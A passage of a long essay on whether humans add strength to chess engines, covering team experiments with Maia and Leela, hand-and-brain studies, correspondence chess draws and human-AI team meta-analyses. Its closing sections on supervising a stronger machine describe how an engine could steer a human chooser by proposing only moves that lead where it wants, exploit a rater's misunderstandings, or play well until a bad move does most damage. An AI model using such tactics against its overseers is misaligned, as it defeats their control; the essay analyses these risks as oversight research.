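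Besides the random manager, Shoresh and Loewenstein tested Stockfish 14, which scored the two proposed moves and picked the better one. They ran it at search depths of 1, 3, 5 and 15.

They also trained a manager from scratch. The team played a batch of games, and whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the researchers had the game played to its end twice, once after Maia's move and once after Leela's, with the current manager deciding all later disagreements. A new network learned from the results which member to follow in which positions, and it became the manager for the next batch. The manager received only the position as input, without the two proposed moves or the rules of chess.

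The last manager was the oracle described earlier, which plays out both moves against the actual opponent before choosing. The last column below converts the scores to rating points.

| Player or manager | Score | Elo relative to Maia alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | 0 |
| Stockfish as manager, depth 1 | 0.478 | +55 |
| Stockfish as manager, best depth | 0.501 | +71 |
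| Learned manager | 0.544 | +101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

Stockfish and the learned manager both achieved synergy, since their teams did better than either member alone. Stockfish's result is surprisingly modest. Playing by itself at depth 15, it would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent, but when it had to choose between two amateur moves, its team only matched that opponent. Searching more deeply hardly improved its choices. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to what they call the "curse of knowledge", the problem noted earlier that Stockfish chooses moves as if its team will play as well as it does.

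They also conclude that knowing the team's members matters more than being a chess expert, because the learned manager scored higher than Stockfish. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for synergy. They report a z-score of 2.95, but the lead is only about two standard errors if both scores are subject to chance. The learned manager had also trained against this opponent, and Stockfish had not, so it may have learned the opponent's weaknesses as well as its team's.

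Shoresh and Loewenstein saw "vast headroom" for synergy in the oracle's score. But the oracle has much the same advantage as Carlsen with unlimited undo in Wayne's thought experiment. It can play out one move to the end of the game against the real opponent and still choose the other. Each time the two networks disagree, it has another chance to find a line in which this particular Stockfish blunders. Two similar Leela networks might also score far above their level if the oracle chose between their moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test such a pair, so it's unclear how much of the 311 points depends on Maia playing like a human.

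They then paired the same Maia with three successively stronger Leelas. The opponent was now Stockfish 14 at depths of 4, 7 and 10, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. With the weakest of these Leelas, the learned manager still achieved synergy, though less than Stockfish did as manager. With the other two, neither manager improved on Leela alone. At 1,000 games per team, a gain of less than 20 or 30 rating points could have gone undetected, but a gain close to Althöfer's 200 points could not.

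The manager in these unequal teams was Stockfish at depth 15, which searched deeper than the opponent and was presumably stronger than every other engine involved. But Maia's suggestions did not help it when the team included either of the two stronger Leelas. This fits the earlier condition for a gain, because a stronger Leela is more often right when it and Maia disagree. The oracle still produced large gains in all three teams, with the same caveat about its foreknowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein identify the three levels by network and search depth rather than by rating, so their results do not establish the Elo difference at which synergy disappears.

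### How much chess does the manager need to know?

The learned manager started without any knowledge of chess, so Shoresh and Loewenstein examined its network to see whether it had learned any. They measured attention, the weight the network gives each square when making its decision. The network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to attacked pieces than to safe ones, although nobody had shown it how pieces move. When they shuffled the pieces on the board, the extra weight on attacked pieces disappeared.

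The network seems to have learned which kinds of position suited which member, rather than learning to predict Maia's and Leela's moves and then evaluate them, as Stockfish did. Over 10,000 positions, it gave no more attention to the squares involved in those moves than to the squares involved in random legal moves.

Those kinds are harder to identify. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions in which the manager preferred each member on 15 features, such as material, mobility and pawn structure. By the traditional count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a rook 5, the team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points where the manager preferred Maia and only 1 point where it preferred Leela. Maia may have been better at finishing off won games, but all of the differences were small compared with the variation among positions.

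In 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko found that people were better at positional problems, particularly those involving pawn structure, and machines were better at tactics. Althöfer divided the work in Dreihirn along the same lines. The experiment with modern networks produced no such rule. A simple weighted sum of the 15 features, trained in the same way, always followed the same member. A deep network using the same features achieved synergy, with a score of 0.47, but nobody can extract a rule from a deep network by reading it. The result does not refute Althöfer, because he chose based on what the proposed moves were meant to achieve, and the features describe only the position.

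Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a manager needs some knowledge of chess but soon stops benefiting from more. The scores support the second claim, at least for Stockfish. The main evidence for the first is that the learned manager acquired some knowledge, which doesn't prove that it needed it.

### What a simulated human leaves out

Maia could have stopped playing like a human once Leela's moves led the game into unfamiliar positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked this with 10,000 cases in which the two networks proposed different moves. Maia still proposed more captures, checks and castling moves than Leela did, and fewer moves on the edges of the board, all of which match known human habits. But Maia did not share the human tendency to overlook backward moves.

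Maia resembles human players in these respects, but it is not a substitute for a person in the team. Unlike Maia, a person can calculate a few moves ahead, learn over several games what a partner does badly, and lose patience with that partner. Some of these differences would help a real player and others would hurt, so a team with a real player could score higher or lower than the teams with Maia did.

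The roles also differ from those in Dreihirn, since the imitation human is one of the proposers and none of the managers resembles a human. An experiment closer to Althöfer's would have two engines propose moves and Maia choose the one it predicts a human is more likely to play. This would show whether human instinct at the 1900 level adds anything, but still not whether human thought does.

### Engines built for a weaker partner

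If Stockfish's choices were poor because they depended on strong play afterward, an engine should do better by planning for the moves its partner will actually make. Strong human players already do this. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain in hand and brain, he often picks inferior moves that suit a weaker hand. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built engines on the same principle in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024).

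The experiments tested new engines as the strong partner in two team formats. In the tag team, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two may not consult. In hand and brain, the strong partner names the kind of piece to move and the weak partner picks the move. In the main tests, both teams had the 1100-rated Maia as the weak partner, and the opposing team's strong partner was a version of Leela that plays at roughly 3050. Since only the strong partners differed, a score above 50 per cent means that the new engine was the better partner.

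The simplest of the three engines, Tree, adds a search to Maia that assumes everyone plays like Maia. Expector uses Leela's evaluations but averages them over the weak players' likely moves. In the tag team, it considers the next two moves and all four combinations of who might play them. In hand and brain, it names the piece for which Maia's probable moves have the best average result. Attuned is Leela with extra training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

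| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(Expector and Attuned had separate versions for each format, and the last column gives those for the tag team. Another table in the paper has slightly different hand-and-brain scores for these two engines, 55 and 56 per cent.)

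All three were better partners than Leela, although Leela would easily beat each of them in an ordinary game. Tree was the best brain, even though it scored only half a per cent against Leela when each played alone, which puts it some 900 rating points behind. Weakness alone was no advantage, since Maia did very badly in the strong role.

The engines traded some of the quality of their own moves for better moves from their partners. In Expector's tag-team games, its moves lost an average of 0.21 percentage points more in winning chances than Leela's, but its Maia partner lost 0.84 points less per move than the Maia on Leela's team.

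Some of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing team's weak player. To separate this effect from the benefit of helping a partner, Hamade and colleagues tested one version of Expector designed only to trick the opposing Maia and another designed only to help its own. The first scored 62.5 per cent and the second 57. Against an opponent with no weak member, only the benefit of helping would remain, and a score of 57 per cent corresponds to about 50 rating points. In hand and brain, Tree's choices of piece made its partner Maia's moves slightly worse on average, and Tree won because its opponents made larger mistakes in reply.

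In a control game from the same study, Maia played alone against the team of Leela and Maia and scored 40 per cent. Leela, rated around 3050, therefore made the 1100-rated Maia only about 70 points stronger by choosing the kind of piece to move on every turn. Even with the right piece chosen, Maia could still make many bad moves. A list of Leela's three best moves would exclude most of these, so how a proposer narrows the choice probably matters more to a weak chooser than how strong the proposer is.

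The engines' success also depended on their partner. Those designed for the 1900-rated Maia still beat Leela when they played with the 1100-rated one, but engines designed for the weaker Maia did not always win with the stronger one. In hand and brain, Attuned's score fell to 37.5 per cent after this switch. Engines designed for Maia also lost to Leela when their partner was a weakened Stockfish, even though it was about as strong as Maia.

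Real players vary in style too. Hamade and colleagues tested Expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players, but gave it only the generic Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3 per cent, and it was clearly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. With two further players, most of the benefit came from giving Expector a model of the specific person. It scored 68 and 66.5 per cent with that model, and 57 and 53 per cent with the generic one.

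All of these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) supports their premise. It reports that engines often recommend sequences of moves that most players, especially non-experts, cannot follow.

### People who could hand over part of each move

Kevin Yang, a US national master and student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked on an experiment that teamed people with Maia. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* is his account of the first stage, which had eight players. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to 21 players in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*.

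The players came from a local chess club, were between 18 and 29 years old, and had online blitz ratings from 400 to 2200. On every turn they chose whether to be the brain or the hand. Playing the hand is much like choosing among moves a computer proposes, because Maia, as the brain, has already narrowed the options. Maia played at 1500 throughout, but the players knew only that their partner was an AI.

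After some practice positions, each person played one full game with White against a computer opponent rated about the same as they were. The researchers recorded the choice of role and the quality of each move, tracked the players' eyes by webcam, and estimated their surprise from video of their faces. Afterwards the players filled in a questionnaire and talked through the game with a titled player.

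Trust in Maia averaged 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 6. That is the midpoint, though Nargund and colleagues call it a lack of trust. Players rated their team's cohesion lower, at 2.4. Winners gave higher ratings on every question, but the difference was statistically significant only for cohesion. Because players gave their ratings after the game, it is hard to tell whether trust reflects the partner or the result.

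The interviews are more informative about how trust changed. One player lost a knight early because of a move by Maia, and from then on chose the brain role to limit "the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Another could not tell how good Maia was but kept relying on it, reasoning that it might see further ahead. A third became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose. Some players tested Maia, for example by taking the hand role when a piece was under attack to see whether it would name that piece. The players reconstructed their reasoning after the game, so their explanations may not always match what caused their choices.

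Players changed roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Yang reported that players in the first stage did so more often in complex positions, but with 21 players the difference was no longer significant. Switching was still associated with worse play. Moves on those turns lost 79 centipawns on average, compared with 60 on other turns. Switching may have distracted people, and one described the brain role as "double thinking", because it meant guessing what Maia would do with the piece. Equally, people may have switched when they were already unsure what to do. Their gaze wandered more over the board just before a switch, which fits either explanation.

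The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, a good score against opponents of the players' own level. But nobody played the same opponents without Maia, and Maia did not play them alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, says that such studies should measure the human, the program and the team wherever possible. Without separate results for the human and the program, the score cannot show that Maia helped, let alone synergy. A lower-rated player could have gained simply from having a 1500-rated partner.

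Each person played only one game, so the study also cannot show how people would behave after weeks with the same partner. It provides little evidence about working with a far stronger engine. Maia was weaker than some of the players, so they had good reason to watch it closely. Yang expects that a person paired with Stockfish would almost always let it choose the piece.

### What one well-timed move is worth

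Shoresh and Loewenstein inferred that a weaker member's useful contributions are few but important. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) studied a similar question with the roles reversed, letting a strong engine help a weak player on one, two or three turns per game. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to 1500, played each other, and a third copy at its maximum setting of 3190 could replace a few of White's moves. Each score below is an average over a million games. Without help, White scored 0.515.

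| Moves replaced | Random turns | Gain above a fixed threshold | Gain compared with waiting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |

Giving a weak player one strong move at a random moment made no measurable difference. The player's own move is often nearly as good, and when it isn't, the player still has plenty of chances to lose the advantage later. One strong move at a well-chosen moment was worth about 140 rating points, far more than five strong moves at random moments, which produced a score of 0.585.

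In the threshold version, the program compares White's expected score after the weak player's likely moves with the expected score after the strong engine's move, and steps in when the difference is large enough. Under the better rule, the program also estimates the gain from saving its help for later, so it may pass up a good opportunity if a better one is likely to come. It still makes mistakes about when to wait. When Keren let the program play out both the current opportunity and the next one and keep the better result, the score for a single move rose from 0.705 to 0.743.

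These results show that some decisions in a game matter much more than others, so a chooser who overrides an engine less than once per game can still make a difference. They don't show that a weak chooser could find the right moment to do so. In Keren's simulations, the strong engine decides when to step in, and it can compare its own move with the weak player's. A person deciding whether to override a stronger engine has to recognise the engine's mistake without being able to calculate as well as it does.

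The gain would also be smaller with people. Keren compared how Stockfish and human players scored from positions in which White had reached an expected score of 0.75 by move 30. The 1500-rated Stockfish scored 0.81, while Lichess players of about the same rating scored 0.64 because they wasted the advantage more often. Keren therefore suggests subtracting about 0.08 from the simulated scores, which gives a human player roughly 0.63 after one well-timed move.

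## Does a human still add strength to the engines of today?

In most of these experiments, a program took the person's place. Real people still work with the strongest engines in correspondence chess, where opponents send each other moves over months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, lets players use any engine. Its standard time limit is ten moves in 50 days, and players in the championship final play all their games, usually 16, at the same time.

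Every player is therefore free to work as a centaur, with much more time than anyone had in freestyle chess. If a person can still add strength to a current engine, the effect should be easier to find here than in the Other Game, where the person has less freedom. But the players all have the same kind of help, so their results against each other don't show how they would do against an engine alone.

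### How often anybody wins

The share of decisive games in the world championship finals has fallen almost to nothing.

| Final | Began | Games finished | Decisive | Decisive, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17th | 2002 | 136 | 43% | 30% |
| 29th | 2015 | 136 | 10% | 10% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 13% | 3% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 7% | 0% |
| 34th | 2024 | about 57 | 0% | 0% |

The last column leaves out four players whose results distort the totals. According to the Chessgames page *17th Correspondence World Championship (2002)*, two of the 17 finalists lost 26 of the 58 decisive games. The crosstable in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* needs no such correction. In the 32nd final, Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*. A member of the US Chess forum ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and reported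 in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* that the final positions were even, so Bock had probably stopped playing.

No game in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, was won through play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) counts 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former world champion. The ten players who still had unfinished games against him had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The other six had already drawn with him and finished half a point behind.

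ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, so it started with 15. Tani (2026) writes in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54 per cent of the games had finished by late August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws". Quick draws finish first, so any wins are more likely to come from the games still in progress. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the draw rate at around 98 per cent in many other correspondence tournaments.

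Even after 126 draws, the true rate of decisive games could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent. If the better player won every one of those decisive games, he would score 51.2 per cent, a lead of about 8 rating points. Any remaining differences between the finalists in chess understanding, diligence or equipment therefore have very little effect on their scores.

### What the players say they contribute

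Jon Edwards, the American who won the 32nd final, writes in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that his machines are "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves". He says the best players make the decision themselves because engines do not offer perfect clarity in every position. When the engines score several moves about equally, he chooses the one that fits his plan.

Edwards's title is some evidence for this. Four players tied for first with nine points, as MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reports, and Edwards won on tie-break. Nine points from 16 games requires two more wins than losses. A win over Bock could supply only one of these, so each of the four had to beat at least one other player. The whole event had only four such wins, so each leader must have had exactly one. In over two years of play, Edwards therefore beat one opponent who had not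 collapsed. That win could have come from his judgement, a better computer or a newer engine.

For example, he says that in a game against Lobanov, computers and people had overlooked a bishop move on turn 12 because it appears to lose a piece, even when the engine searches deeply. This resembles the queen check that Günes's engines underrated in 2014. The bishop move would be a true correction of an engine, as long as the engine doesn't find it when given more time.

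The other example is a game against Osipov in the final, which Edwards badly wanted to win to extend his narrow lead. In the passage quoted in the TalkChess thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, he explains that he needed to make Osipov push a pawn one square while avoiding the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. This took him 38 moves, in a sequence he says no computer would consider or find.

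The claim is plausible. Thirty-eight moves are 76 half-moves, and when an engine scores every quiet move about the same, its scores give little basis for preferring those that lead towards a distant goal. A person with a plan can choose among them without weakening the position. But Edwards found no win afterwards, and the game was drawn after 119 moves, so whatever he may have added that the engine lacked did not change his score.

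Edwards himself thinks the room for such contributions is shrinking. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written soon after his victory, he says that two years earlier it had still been possible to overcome the available hardware and software. He attributes the change to neural networks, but they can explain only part of it, since the adjusted share of decisive games had already fallen from 30 to 10 per cent before Stockfish used one.

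Other players and programmers are less impressed by the human's part. In another TalkChess thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) wrote after the first 55 draws that they were no surprise with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. Uri Blass, who had argued with Althöfer about k-best mode in 1999, partly disagreed. He would be surprised if every move came from Stockfish, because players can also draw with moves that Stockfish does not suggest but does not rate as mistakes. He did believe that all the players checked their moves with it.

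If Blass is right, the finalists override their engines fairly often, and the overrides neither help nor hurt. He also said he would not be surprised by a single win caused by an error in copying the engine's move, but there were no wins. Two of the eventual champions, Javier Ros Padilla and Angel Acevedo Villalba, agreed a draw after 15 moves, having started to repeat the position.

### Kulveit and Cowen

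*Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post based mostly on the ideas of Jan Kulveit of the ACS research group, lists chess, go and shogi as fields that have reached the AI period. In this period, the AI does about as well as a team of people and AI systems, and the human contribution is "negligible to negative". The post says AI progress in any field first goes through a human period and then a "cyborg period", in which such teams beat both people alone and AI alone.

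One reader asked for clear evidence that this is true of chess. A second argued that a human with an engine cannot be weaker than the engine, because the human could always play the engine's move. That is true only if the human knows when to accept its move. Another comment describes a person whose advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9 per cent of cases and who can't reliably recognise the other 0.1 per cent. If the stakes are equal, the condition derived earlier means that such a person would have to be 999 times as likely to override a wrong move as a right one before the team gained anything.

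A commenter in the same discussion offers a more practical definition of the AI period. The commenter accepts that a top human may still contribute something, but guesses that a team could get better results by replacing that person with more hardware, for example by spending a million dollars on computing. By this definition, the AI period has arrived for most practical purposes. This is a weaker claim than calling the human contribution "negligible", because a person may add 20 rating points and still be a poor way to spend the money.

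Correspondence chess still attracts players. Entries for the preliminaries of its world championship rose from 180 to 221 between 2025 and 2026, although Tani is not sure of finding 17 players for the next final, planned for 2027. One reader proposed that chess will have left the cyborg period only when correspondence chess becomes so dull that people stop playing it, and by that standard it hasn't left yet. But people also play for enjoyment and titles, so the number of entries is weak evidence of whether they improve the engines' moves.

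Tyler Cowen, the economist whose book on freestyle chess came up earlier, had predicted this. As Behavioral Scientist summarises his view, a machine at first adds little, then benefits from human help, then needs only an occasional hint, and finally does best if people leave it alone. In December 2018, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* that the last stage had apparently arrived, and his advice was to "just let AlphaZero rip". He was responding to new data on AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

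Yet Cowen thought a human might again add strength. There was only one AlphaZero, and he doubted that it played perfectly. Once several such programs existed, they would sometimes choose different moves, and a person could compare the moves, query the programs further and find a better answer. He called it "at least possible (though not necessary)" that a person would do this better than a machine.

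Half of his forecast came true, in that engines disagree again, but the wins did not return. Leela learned in the same way as AlphaZero, Stockfish added a neural network of its own, and correspondence players can run both for days before they decide. Two strong engines can propose different moves that both lead to a draw, so choosing between them doesn't change the result.

### Why are nearly all the games drawn?

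The draws alone are not enough to tell whether Kulveit is right, because they have at least three possible explanations. The humans may add nothing, so that each final is in effect a tournament between copies of the same few engines. The humans may all add about the same amount, so that their contributions cancel out. Or play may now be so close to perfect that a better choice rarely changes the result.

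The earlier formula, gain = n·d·(q − p), helps distinguish these cases. If the human adds nothing, they pick the better move no more often than the engine does, so q is no higher than p. If the two players' contributions cancel, q exceeds p by the same margin for both. If play is near-perfect, d is close to zero because both moves keep the draw, so the gain is also close to zero however well the human chooses.

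Cancelling cannot be the whole explanation, because 16 people of different experience would have had to contribute almost equally in game after game. In the 15-move draw above, one player had an ICCF rating of 2404 and the other 2508. If human skill still decided games, some of these differences should have produced a win, as they regularly did in 2002.

The evidence for near-perfect play is better, and some of the best comes from hardware. In the test mentioned earlier, extra processor threads made Stockfish much stronger. Uski wrote that one finalist, Tansel Turgut, was using two server processors with 256 threads in total. If so, he probably had much more computing power than many of his rivals, yet his only win was the game that Dronov could not finish. Extra hardware matters less when everyone has days per move, but it very likely still adds something. If that advantage doesn't show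 up in the results, they are poor evidence that a good chess player adds nothing.

Skill also leads to draws among human players, though on a smaller scale. The Spectator Australia notes that fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches were decisive, and attributes this to modern players making far fewer mistakes. People don't take those draws as a sign that Carlsen's judgement adds nothing.

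A high draw rate can also hide the harm a person does, because someone who overrides the engine with a slightly worse move will usually still draw. The finals therefore fit Kulveit's "negligible" well but are little evidence for or against "negative". They do show that experienced people with plenty of time rarely weaken an engine's play enough to lose. A casual player who overrode the engine whenever he disliked its move would presumably do much worse.

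To separate the explanations, someone would have to enter an engine that plays its own first choice, with the same programs, hardware and thinking time as its opponents. It would play some games from the usual starting position and others from unbalanced openings, in which one side is already close to winning.

| Unaided engine plays from | If humans add nothing | If contributions cancel | If draws hide the contribution |
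|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting position | It draws | It loses some games | It draws |
| Unbalanced openings | It keeps up with the teams | It falls behind | It falls behind |

The engine would have to play each unbalanced opening with both colours, as in engine tests. The claim that play is near perfect concerns the game rather than the human, so it could be true alongside either of the other claims. The last column assumes that the human has something to add and that the draws hide it.

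Nobody seems to have played a match on these terms with the engines of the 2020s. An engine finished ahead of the best centaur in the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, but that was three years before Stockfish had a neural network. A new match would need many games to detect a small advantage. If it had 136 games, as in a full world final, and half were drawn, the team would need a lead of about 40 rating points for the result to be statistically significant. Detecting a lead of 20 points would take about 600 games. The 33rd world final took almost three years to complete its 136 games.

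Records of the players' overrides, like those proposed earlier for freestyle games, would be an easier source of evidence. An organiser could replay each position from both the engine's move and the player's move, with engines on both sides. If every replay ends in a draw, the override made no difference. If the player's move sometimes wins where the engine's does not, that would support Edwards's account of his own contribution, which a single drawn game cannot do.

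### New openings and new ways of scoring

ICCF has known about the problem since at least around 2010, when an agenda for its Congress, the annual meeting that decides on the rules, listed "Draws in Modern CC" as a topic. The main recent change only helps to separate players who finish level. The rules that ICCF (2025) put into force include an optional tie-break called the Prediction Criterion, and players in events that use it do not need more wins than losses to earn a title. The Janko Bohak Memorial, an open tournament, adopted the tie-break in October 2025, according to the German federation's news page, BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* (2025).

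ICCF's rules for 2026 contain two changes that could affect draws, though ICCF does not present either as a remedy (ICCF 2026). It now has a full world championship cycle for Chess960, in which opening preparation matters much less. When a player dies, adjudicators will usually decide his unfinished games. If they had judged Dronov's ten unfinished games in the 33rd final to be drawn, all 17 players would have finished with eight points.

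The federation has no plans to ban engines. From 2026 its rules explicitly require rated events to allow computers. Its Rules Committee discussed a separate rated division without engines, but the idea did not get a majority, according to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*.

Two experiments of late 2025 go further and change what the players are trying to achieve. One uses a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. Nickel organised the 78-game event with ten correspondence grandmasters and three players of the next lower title, and Rutar gave $2,000 in prize money. According to the reader comments below Nickel's article, one of them by Rutar, a win counts 5–0. A draw counts 3–1 in favour of the side with more material at the end, or 2–2 if material is level or the game ends before move 31. Rutar's points serve as the tie-break.

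One reader objected that more material is not always an advantage, and that players would avoid sacrifices, which could lead to even more draws. Rutar expects the system to favour White considerably, so Black would regard a level draw as a success.

Under Rutar's rules, a human could gain points without being better at chess. Engines are designed to win or avoid losing, not to finish a drawn game a pawn ahead, so a person who steers the game that way is pursuing a goal that the engine lacks. If strong players score well under these rules, they may be correcting a mismatch between the engine's goal and the tournament's, and reprogramming the engine could remove their advantage.

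The other experiment, a new high-level ICCF tournament, is closer to the proposed test. A TalkChess member linked to it in *ICCF tries to value draws*, a discussion started by Uski (2025). The tournament uses unbalanced openings like those of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs. Harvey Williamson, one of the players, was pleased to play in an event where "99% of the games will not be draws".

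If he is right, the event may be as uninformative as one in which 99 per cent of the games are drawn. When an opening is winning for White, every competent team wins with White and loses with Black, so nobody gets ahead. The most useful openings lie near the boundary between a win and a draw, where one accurate choice can change the result. But even with those openings, unless an unaided engine also competes, the results could show only that some teams are better than others, not what the people contributed.

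### People and AI in other tasks

Researchers have compared people, AI and teams of both far more often outside chess than in it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) collects 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

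They compared the team with the human alone and with whichever member was better alone. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results vary.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---:|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

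On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member working alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that loss runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The split by whether the human or the AI was better alone matters more for chess. If results follow a normal distribution, the difference of −0.54 when the AI was better puts the average team below about 70 per cent of the AI's solo results.

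Two of the experiments illustrate the split. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. In the terms used for chess, they have a higher q where the AI has a lower p.

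The pattern also agrees with Shoresh and Loewenstein's teams, which stopped gaining once Leela was much stronger than Maia. But the pattern is an average over very different tasks, and a negative average does not rule out synergy in a particular one. Althöfer's early Dreihirn teams seem to have achieved it with engines that were already stronger than he was. The type of task also made a difference. Teams lost ground when they had to choose among given options, as a player does when picking a move from a list. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed a small gain, but it could have been due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

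The participants in such experiments usually have a short session with an unfamiliar system, while correspondence players have worked with engines for years and can check anything they doubt. That probably explains why the finals show no loss comparable to the one in the meta-analysis, although a small loss would not appear in the results because a slightly worse position in chess can usually still be drawn.

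Chess also gives people less to contribute than many other tasks do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts with statistical formulas and, according to Behavioral Scientist, found only one case in twenty that he could generously award to the experts. But he recognised that a person should overrule a formula when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. If a formula gives a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, for example, someone who learns that he is in hospital with a broken leg should overrule it. A chess engine has the complete position, so a person can add only what is not on the board, such as the opponent's habits or the state of the tournament.

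## Can a human who chooses the moves supervise a machine that plays better?

A person who adds nothing to an engine's strength may still choose its moves to keep control of what it does. Strength and control need separate tests. The person adds strength if the team scores more than the engine alone, and has control if the game goes differently depending on what the person wants.

A player who likes quiet positions, and takes the engine's second move whenever it is quieter, loses some points but keeps a good deal of control. A player who always takes the engine's first move loses no points, but the game would have gone the same way without them, even though every move needed their consent.

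If the engine and the person share the goal of winning, the person's control matters mainly when the engine makes a mistake. It matters more if the machine's goal is different or unknown to the person. Some researchers who worry about such machines have turned to chess, where machines have been stronger than people for two decades.

### Judging the steps instead of the result

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines a human called Hugh and a machine called Arthur in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An approval-directed chess engine would therefore play the move it predicts Hugh would rate highest, whereas an ordinary engine plays the move it predicts will lead to the best result. Unlike the person in the Other Game, who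 approves each move, Hugh doesn't have to be present, because Arthur only predicts his approval.

The drawback is that Arthur plays moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not actually be good. Christiano says the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. If Hugh is a club player, Arthur will reject a winning sacrifice that Hugh would consider unsound even after hours of thought.

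Christiano proposes getting around this limit by having Hugh rate smaller steps. In chess, Hugh could rate the program's choices about how to explore the game tree instead of its final move. He may not be able to tell whether a queen check wins, but he can judge that a check that drives the king into the open deserves a deeper search than a rook retreat. A program makes an enormous number of these choices, and Arthur can predict how Hugh would rate each one if he thought about it carefully. Christiano expects the resulting system to be much smarter than Hugh.

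He accepts that a system built from approved steps may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he calls this a feature. It is a feature if the aim is strength, but it is a problem for control, because Hugh could approve of every step in the search and still be unable to tell whether the final move serves his purposes. Hugh may also be wrong about the steps, since a change to an engine's search can look sensible but make the engine weaker.

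The result also depends on how Hugh rates moves. Suppose he rates the best move 1 and every other move 0, and Arthur assumes that Hugh can tell whether a sacrifice works. The sacrifice has a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise loses, while a solid alternative has an expected score of 0.7. Arthur expects the sacrifice to be rated 0.6 and the solid move 0.4, so he plays the sacrifice, although the solid move is worth more. Christiano makes the same point with a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. He recommends marking down risky actions and giving ratings that reflect how good or bad each outcome would be.

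If Hugh rates moves lazily and superficially, Christiano expects Arthur to play listlessly rather than turn against him. A harder case is a bad move that Hugh rates highly because he misunderstands it, since a machine that searches for high ratings would find and play such moves. Christiano proposes making the machine's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that it never searches for Hugh's errors. He thinks the most important open question about the idea is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent machine this way without it developing goals of its own.

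### What the chooser cannot prevent

In a selection format, the person controls only what differs between the proposals. If all three proposed moves allow an exchange of queens, the person cannot prevent it. A computer designed to reach a particular kind of position could get there by proposing only moves that lead to it, even though the person would still have three moves to choose from every turn. Letting the person reject all the proposals or enter their own move would remove this problem.

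Human supervision would not help with moves whose purpose the chooser can't see. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) mentions endgames with at most six pieces, for which a database contains perfect play. Some of the perfect moves look weird to people. A strong player may be unable to tell one winning move from two that only draw. The chooser could look up the answer in the database, but would then be relying on one machine to check another.

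Without such a check, the human can judge the machine by its record. A good record is useful evidence about a machine that makes the same kinds of mistake from game to game, but weak evidence about one that plays well until a bad move would do the most damage.

### Advisers that may want the player to lose

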